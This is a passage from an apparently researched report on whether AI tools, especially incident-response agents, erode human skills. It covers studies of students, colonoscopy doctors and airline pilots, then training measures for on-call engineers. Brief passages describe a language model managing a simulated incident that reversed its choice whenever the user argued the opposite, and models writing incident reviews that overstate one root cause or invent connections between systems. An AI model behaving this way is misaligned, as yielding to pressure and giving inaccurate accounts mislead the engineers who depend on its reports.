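Other experiments suggest that AI can help people learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that one study session raised test scores by about one standard deviation for students without AI, and that the gain was about a quarter larger for students with access to it. A smaller advantage remained a week later. Fan adds that the students who gained most had asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who had it write text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

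The best evidence that the kind of help matters comes from a trial by Bastani and colleagues, described by Fan, because the researchers controlled how the AI helped. Among about a thousand high-school students, those with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems than students with no AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better on practice problems, with no detected loss on the exam. Incident agents usually deliver a conclusion and a fix, so they are more like the ordinary tutor.

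School mathematics is very different from operating a cloud service, and one term is short compared with a career. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) covers a longer period, following 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Yao looked for signs of AI use in their practice records, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick retries after an error. In the study, these signs predicted smaller gains in skill among people who seemed to use AI in place of practice, but not among those who used it alongside practice. Yao points out that two programmers can produce the same work with AI but differ in how much they have learned. However, the records do not prove who used AI, and a programmer who had improved without it would also make fewer retries.

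### Experienced doctors after AI arrives

All these studies concern learning. The best-known evidence that experts lose a skill they already have comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four Polish centres for about three months before and three months after the centres introduced AI software for colonoscopy. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others, and the main comparison included only examinations done without it. All 19 doctors were experienced and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

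Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards they found one in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Rogelberg (2025) reports that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible.

The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advised against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The second group of patients was slightly younger and included more men, though the result barely changed when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. Workload is harder to rule out, because busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The number of examinations,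 including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects further objections. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and the number of advanced adenomas stayed the same. The average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly either, but it dropped from 0.54 to 0.43 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, so that result gives the critics little support.

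Another figure in the study suggests that AI was not the only cause. Even with the software switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before it was introduced. This difference could be chance, but a change in patients or workload would produce the same pattern.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres, a simpler measure than the Polish one because it needs no laboratory test.

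| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After they stopped using it, their detection rate was not reliably different from their rate before AI, once Pedersen and colleagues had adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed, but given the statistical uncertainty, the trial could have missed a fall of up to about five percentage points.

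Both results may be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors may pay less attention while they are used to having AI, then recover when it is gone. If the same is true of engineers, those with weeks to readjust could recover, but an engineer whose agent fails in the middle of an outage may not have time.

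Evidence on doctors remains thin. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, calls another colonoscopy study reassuring. According to Pedersen and colleagues, doctors' unaided detection in that study held steady after AI arrived, but the study ran for three years, long enough for the doctors to have improved for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who had trained with AI later performed better, but this finding is based on only six doctors.

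An engineer whose agent investigates every alert gets much less practice than the Polish doctors did. The doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, and even with it they moved the camera and inspected the bowel themselves. Diagnosing an outage also depends more on reasoning from several kinds of evidence than on noticing something on a screen, so the size of the Polish decline is weak evidence of how much skill an engineer might lose.

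### Hand-flying and thinking in the cockpit

Airline pilots' work is closer to that of on-call engineers, because they supervise an automatic system for long periods and take over when it cannot handle a situation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly through routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation.

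The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious problems with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Their performance on these tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying.

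These results suggest that thinking skills fade sooner than hand-flying, but the researchers did not test the same pilots before and after years of automated flight, so they could not measure how much skill the pilots lost. Pilots also train regularly in simulators and fly aircraft that change little from month to month. A cloud service may change every day, so engineers have more to keep up with. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* therefore treats aviation as a template for thinking about AI and skill, and considers the evidence from AI itself still weak.

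### What engineers notice themselves

Surveys record what software engineers believe has changed, which may differ from what a test would show. De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, asked 119 practitioners about their use of language models. Most of the reliance they described was practical, in that they used AI routinely because it saved effort. Some consulted it before documentation or colleagues but still checked its output.

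In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers reported that with AI they spent less effort breaking problems into parts, reading documentation and reviewing colleagues' code, but they reported little change in writing and fixing code. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) links incomplete checking of AI-written code to a weaker sense of ownership and poorer understanding. It also says shared team conventions can help developers understand code they did not write, which suggests that personal practice is not the only way to know a system.

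Engineers may overestimate or underestimate how much their skills have faded. The students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment recognised that they understood less with the agent and still preferred it. But de Jong cites an experiment in which language models improved people's results and made them overconfident about their accuracy.

Programmers' reports of which activities they do less are more informative than their opinions of their own skill. By reading documentation and colleagues' code, engineers learn about parts of a system they did not build. If they do less of both, they may know less about those parts when an incident starts.

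### Which parts of system knowledge are likeliest to fade

Engineers will probably become less fluent with commands when an agent runs them, but this is the easiest loss to repair because they can look commands up. The pilots retained their hand-flying skills fairly well with little practice, although typing a rarely used command depends more on memory than steering does. The loss matters most when the agent is unavailable during an urgent incident.

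Diagnostic skill is more at risk, especially among newcomers. The learning gap in Shen and Tamkin's trial was widest for debugging, and the pilots struggled most to work out what was happening. Neither experiment involved an outage, but both suggest that people need to diagnose problems themselves to become or stay good at it. The evidence that experienced engineers would lose the ability is weaker, because the Polish result is disputed and the Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss.

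Up-to-date knowledge of the system is the skill most likely to fade, and senior engineers are as exposed as newcomers. No experiment has tested this in on-call engineers, but their knowledge can become outdated even if they forget nothing. Suppose that changes to a service each month make wrong 10% of what an engineer still has right about it. After six months without learning anything new, only 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of the engineer's original knowledge is still correct. Investigating incidents is one way to notice such changes, and Balepur and colleagues' work with students shows how little people may learn about a system from accepting changes to it.

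Outdated knowledge slows incident response. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* cites research in which gaps in operational knowledge were a leading cause of delayed mitigation. An agent with a current map of the service can fill many of these gaps, but only while it is running.

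## Ways to keep engineers in practice

Many critics of delegation still want companies to use incident agents. They think engineers can stay skilled if companies limit what the agents do, change how engineers work with them and set aside time for drills. Great Circle, for example, accepts that the productivity gains are real and asks companies to invest in the knowledge that operational work used to build. No published study appears to have tested whether any of these measures preserves on-call engineers' ability to diagnose failures. The case for each therefore rests on indirect evidence and on whether it exercises the skills most at risk, which are diagnosis and up-to-date knowledge of the system.

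Much of the advice comes from people with a commercial interest in it. In Adaptive Capacity Labs' *Uptime Labs* (2025), John Allspaw discloses that he and his colleague Beth Adele Long advise the simulation company Uptime Labs. Rootly sells drills and certificates in partnership with Uptime Labs. Google's exercises are a useful comparison because the company developed them for its own teams.

### Letting agents read but not act

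Long argues for read-only access during incidents mainly on safety grounds. According to Salter, Long considered an exception for trivial cases but decided against it. Long would still use AI to help responders think through a lengthy incident. It could also tell the incident commander which expert to page, or who needs a break after working for many hours.

With a read-only agent, engineers still have to find the right tool, make the change and watch its effect. This keeps them fluent with commands, which is the easiest skill to recover. But the agent can still diagnose the problem for them, so read-only access alone does little to maintain their diagnostic skill, which they need most in a novel outage.

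Letting engineers decide on the fix may not slow the response much. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that dashboards which assemble the evidence for each incident cut Google's average time to mitigation by about 44% in the incidents they support, although engineers still choose the fix. The delay is probably longest at night, when an agent with write access could roll back a release before an engineer gets to a keyboard.

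Companies can also limit what the agent concludes. Google's read-only AI Alert spends about two minutes gathering evidence and focuses on facts that engineers can check, with links to the source data. The vendor incident.io describes a similar rule in *Avoiding the ironies of automation*. Its agent should report, for example, that a code change altered the retry logic and might be worth checking, not that the change caused the fault.

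That leaves the engineer to draw the final conclusion, which takes a little more time. But the nurses in the Ohio State experiment followed misleading predictions even when the data shown beside them contradicted them, so softer wording may not be enough. incident.io offers no test of its rule.

### Keeping people in charge of coordination

*Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management*, a February 2026 Surfing Complexity post by the reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein, points out that incident agents diagnose and mitigate but do not coordinate people. Large incidents need coordination because nobody knows the whole system. For example, the owners of an overloaded database can see that its queries have changed but have to ask another team why.

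An incident manager makes sure that everyone knows the current impact, the hypotheses and who is pursuing each one. An agent can give a latecomer a good summary on request, but the summary soon goes out of date. To do the manager's job, it would have to notice that responders were struggling or had lost track of events, and step in without being asked.

Hochstein also wants several people involved because a single investigator can get stuck on one explanation. A colleague may ask how the investigator knows the problem isn't something else. Hochstein expects that no individual agent will ever completely avoid getting stuck this way.

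In this kind of team, responders treat an agent's diagnosis as one more piece of evidence. Hochstein (2026), in *Dear researchers*, calls current tools hit-and-miss and says it is hard to tell from their output how far to trust them. Allspaw explains that when responders judge a colleague's conclusion, they also consider what the person said earlier in the incident and how they reached it. Responders have to learn to judge an agent too, which they can do only by repeatedly comparing its claims with what turns out to be true.

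NeuBird has since announced an agent for the incident commander's role. An informal test suggests one difficulty. In *Every pilot is ready for engine failure*, Kalache interviewed Hamed Silatani, chief executive of Uptime Labs, who had asked a language model to manage a simulated incident. The model did well until it had to choose between waiting for a supplier to repair a data centre and switching to another one. For ten minutes it reversed its choice whenever Silatani argued the opposite case. This was one trial with an unnamed model, and Silatani sells training for people.

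Coordinating an incident response takes several engineers' time, sometimes at night, but they hear how other teams' systems work and why colleagues suspect a particular cause. However, someone can run incident calls without examining a log, and nobody practices coordinating when an agent resolves an incident alone.

### Writing down a hypothesis first

An engineer could also study the alert and the telemetry, write down the most likely cause and how to check it, and only then open the agent's explanation. This should reduce anchoring on the agent's answer and make the engineer do some diagnosis on every incident.

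The best evidence for having engineers attempt a problem before they see the agent's answer is indirect. In the school mathematics trial, students whose AI tutor gave hints showed no detected loss on a later exam, while those with an ordinary AI tutor did worse. Attempting the problem first may work in a similar way, but the trial did not test that.

The delay can be small because the agent keeps working while the engineer thinks. Claude took a median of 14 minutes at Anthropic, which leaves the engineer plenty of time to form a view, but the agent in AWS's trial took only 36 seconds. With an agent that fast, the company would have to hide the agent's conclusion until the engineer had entered their own or a short timer had run out. In a severe outage, the company should show the agent's conclusion immediately.

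The written guesses would also give the company a record it now lacks of what its engineers can work out unaided. It could compare the guesses with the confirmed causes to see whether accuracy changes over the years. But a tired engineer could type "bad release" every time and often be right, so the company would need to look separately at incidents with less common causes.

Asking the agent to explain its reasoning afterwards is easier, but Kalache doubts that it can replace practice, just as nobody learns tennis by watching Serena Williams. The explanations may still help engineers update outdated knowledge. In Google's podcast, Zelesko suggests that AI can teach engineers how production systems fit together and keep that information available.

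### Taking some incidents by hand

Great Circle recommends manual deployments at low-risk times and hands-on troubleshooting in exercises. A team could also handle some routine incidents without the agent. This is the closest substitute for the practice that agents take away, because engineers investigate the real system in its current state.

The obvious objection is that users have to wait while engineers practise. Suppose a team of eight has 27 routine incidents a quarter, each lasting 10 minutes with the agent and 40 minutes without it. If every engineer handles one by hand, total disruption rises from four and a half hours to eight and a half. If users lost the service for the extra half hour, even one such exercise would use more than twice the quarterly downtime allowed under a 99.99% availability commitment.

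Supporters can reply that engineers should practise only on low-impact incidents. The missing tests at Anthropic are a good example, because a delay would have held up colleagues but not customers. In other cases, someone can restore service first, with or without the agent, and the engineer can then look for the cause unaided. The agent could also investigate in the background and reveal its findings if error rates rise or the engineer has made no progress after 15 minutes.

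This answers most of the objection, but low-impact incidents are often simple. They teach engineers how the system normally fails and give them less experience of confusing evidence under pressure. Some outages also cannot be mitigated until someone understands them, which leaves no safe time to practise.

Google is moving away from manual turns, and its AI Operator already handles alone the minor incidents that would suit them best. The evaluation work that Google wants engineers to do instead could keep them partly in practice, because they have to understand an old incident to verify the right mitigation for it.

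### Making people explain what happened

Post-incident reviews let engineers practice without putting users at risk, because service has already been restored. On Palcuie's team, Claude drafts the reviews and people resolve the to-dos it leaves in them. Palcuie still finds that Claude settles too readily on a single root cause and lacks the history behind a system. The to-dos cover only the points Claude marked as uncertain, so someone must also check the rest of the draft.

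In *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future*, Hochstein accepts AI help with collecting the data but wants people to write the report. People often discover that they don't understand something only when they try to explain it in writing. A model may describe a nonexistent connection between two systems, and a reader who doesn't know the systems will find it plausible. A wrong report is also harder to notice than a wrong fix, after which the errors usually continue.

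It would make sense for the agent to assemble the messages and telemetry and for an engineer to write the explanation of causes. DZone similarly advises that engineers keep explaining why an incident happened and deciding what the team learned. The timeline also needs some checking. Allspaw asks which events the AI dismissed as unimportant when it built one.

Engineers who write their own incident reviews would give up some of the time that AI drafts save, though perhaps less than they think. Allspaw cites a 2025 METR experiment in which software developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved since, but a team can easily time its own reviews to see how much AI helps. Writing a review exercises causal reasoning and knowledge of the system, but it cannot teach anyone to choose an action while the service is failing, and the writer already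 knows how the incident ended.

### Drills on paper and on real systems

Google's SRE teams practise that choice in a role-playing game called the Wheel of Misfortune, ideally every week. A game master prepares a scenario, often an old outage that newer engineers weren't there for and longer-serving ones have forgotten. Two engineers act as the primary and secondary responders, and the game master announces an alert.

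Suppose the scenario is a cache failure like those at Anthropic. The responders ask about traffic, and the game master tells them requests have doubled. The responders propose adding servers. The game master says the new servers are running but the errors continue, then plays a manager who warns that the company is losing money. When the responders ask another team for help, the game master plays that team too. Eventually one of the responders asks about the cache. After 30 to 60 minutes, everyone should have learned something, perhaps a new tool or another way to approach the problem.

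The game makes people decide what to examine next, which an agent would normally do for them. But the game master gives responders each relevant fact directly, so they never have to find it in noisy telemetry. Google itself says that no amount of hypothetical exercises will fully prepare an engineer for on-call work. Playing for an hour a week takes a team of eight about 400 working hours a year, plus preparation.

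Engineers can practice with real telemetry by deliberately breaking a running system, a technique called fault injection. Google's Search team does this every quarter in an exercise called "Let's burn a search cluster to the ground!" Participants first discuss what might change, and each predicts what will happen and why. They then damage the system step by step and compare the results with their predictions. Google recommends running the exercise on a copy of the system that serves no users and receives artificial traffic.

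This exercise is particularly useful for correcting outdated knowledge of the system, because a wrong prediction shows engineers what they have misunderstood. Google reports that the exercise regularly uncovers new bugs, since systems do not always fail as gracefully as people expect. The main drawback is that it requires a realistic copy of the system. It also gives less practice at diagnosis, because everyone knows what the team has broken.

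Google tests its response to larger failures in its Disaster Recovery Testing programme (DiRT), which engineers founded in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected* describes DiRT's annual event, in which hundreds of staff spend several days responding to failures that colleagues caused on purpose. The organisers keep leaders and experts out so that others have to manage without them.

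In one exercise, the organisers simulated an earthquake by shutting down a data centre near Google's headquarters. Some teams moved their services to their own workstations, but the organisers then disconnected the headquarters too. The shutdown also broke the login systems in unexpected ways and locked most teams out of their machines. Offices elsewhere had to take over on-call duty, but the system for redirecting alerts to them was also affected.

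DiRT provides some evidence that drills improve incident response. In the first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found the plan, and the organisers learned that the call could hold only 40. People clearly got better at following a procedure, but this is little evidence that drills improve diagnosis. The exercises have also caused accidental outages and lost revenue. Gremlin's *Modernizing Disaster Recovery Testing* (2026) reports that only 33% of organisations run disaster recovery simulations, though Gremlin sells fault-injection tools and benefits if companies are thought to do too little.

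Great Circle proposes a smaller exercise in which a team investigates a problem with its AI tools switched off. Google removes its experts for much the same reason. A company can run Great Circle's exercise as a discussion in an afternoon to learn how much its engineers still know and what they could still do if the tools failed, a question Bird urges teams to ask. One afternoon will probably be more effective at revealing gaps than at filling them.

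### Simulated outages at an invented company

In-house exercises take a lot of preparation. When Silatani ran them at a financial company, he managed one a month at best for about a thousand engineers. If each exercise involved ten people, an engineer would take part about once every eight years.

Uptime Labs sells prebuilt simulations of outages at a fictional company. In the version Kalache describes, an engineer leads the response to a failure at an online shop, using monitoring tools and a Slack channel where language models play the chief executive and customer support. The designers include misleading evidence and choices in which every option has a drawback, and there is no single correct solution. An experienced incident commander then spends five to ten minutes discussing what went well and what to improve.

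Adaptive Capacity Labs calls this format a "staged world" and says researchers have tested and refined it for decades. They developed it in the early 1980s to draw out what nuclear control-room operators knew. A method that reveals expertise may not be as good at building it, so this history is weak evidence that the drills train people. *Incident Groundhog Day* (Silatani, 2024) describes an experiment that compared how 20 incident managers separately responded to the same simulated outage, but did not measure whether practice had improved their performance. Participants in Google's own SRE training praised the hands-on work in survey responses (van Winkel, 2024), which shows that they valued it but not how much they learned.

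A company could gather the missing evidence on whether practice helps by giving its engineers a new simulated outage every six months, the same one for everyone, and having them work without an agent. It could then compare engineers who had practised in between with those who had not.

Silatani divides incident skills into knowledge of one's own environment, an understanding of how technology fails, and the ability to communicate, coordinate and make decisions. An invented company can help with all of these except the first, which is the most likely to fade. Hochstein describes an outage at the social network Bluesky in April 2026 that required both general and local knowledge. Bluesky's servers had run out of the port numbers that distinguish one connection from another. Engineers stopped the immediate failure by having each connection choose a random local address, which made many more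 combinations of address and port available. Someone could learn that principle in any realistic simulation. But the engineers had to investigate Bluesky's own system to find the underlying cause, which was a new internal service that sent very large batches of requests.

### What airlines require of pilots

Advocates of drills often cite airline pilots, who must practise for rare emergencies. Kalache notes that modern turbine engines shut down in flight less than once per 100,000 hours, so a pilot may never experience a shutdown outside a simulator. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires captains to pass a proficiency check every 12 months and to have completed another check or a simulator course within the previous six months. A separate rule, eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, requires recent flying experience within 90 days, an interval similar to Google's old target of one or two on-call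 turns a quarter.

LegalFix's *Proficiency checks* states that since March 2019 captains have had to take the annual check in the type of aircraft they fly. The nearest equivalent for an engineer is a drill on a copy of their own service rather than on an invented online shop. The copy would need constant updating.

Regular practice can also teach the wrong response. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle, so the pilot must lower the nose to recover. The FAA's *Rebuilding Stall Defenses* (2022) quotes a critic of the old simulator training, in which pilots flew a scripted exercise to pass a check and often focused on holding altitude. Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* links this training to the 2009 Colgan Air crash near Buffalo, in which the captain repeatedly pulled back instead of lowering the nose. US accident investigators then called for more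 realistic simulators and training with unexpected, fully developed stalls.

Even good recurrent training may not preserve every skill. The airline pilots in the Boeing 747 experiment trained regularly, yet they had trouble keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments. Engineers also face real incidents that are less predictable than simulator scenarios, as Bird points out, and the failures left to them change whenever an agent improves. Incident drills should therefore change often and sometimes come as a surprise. Google's DiRT organisers, for example, took down several data-centre clusters and offices without notice.
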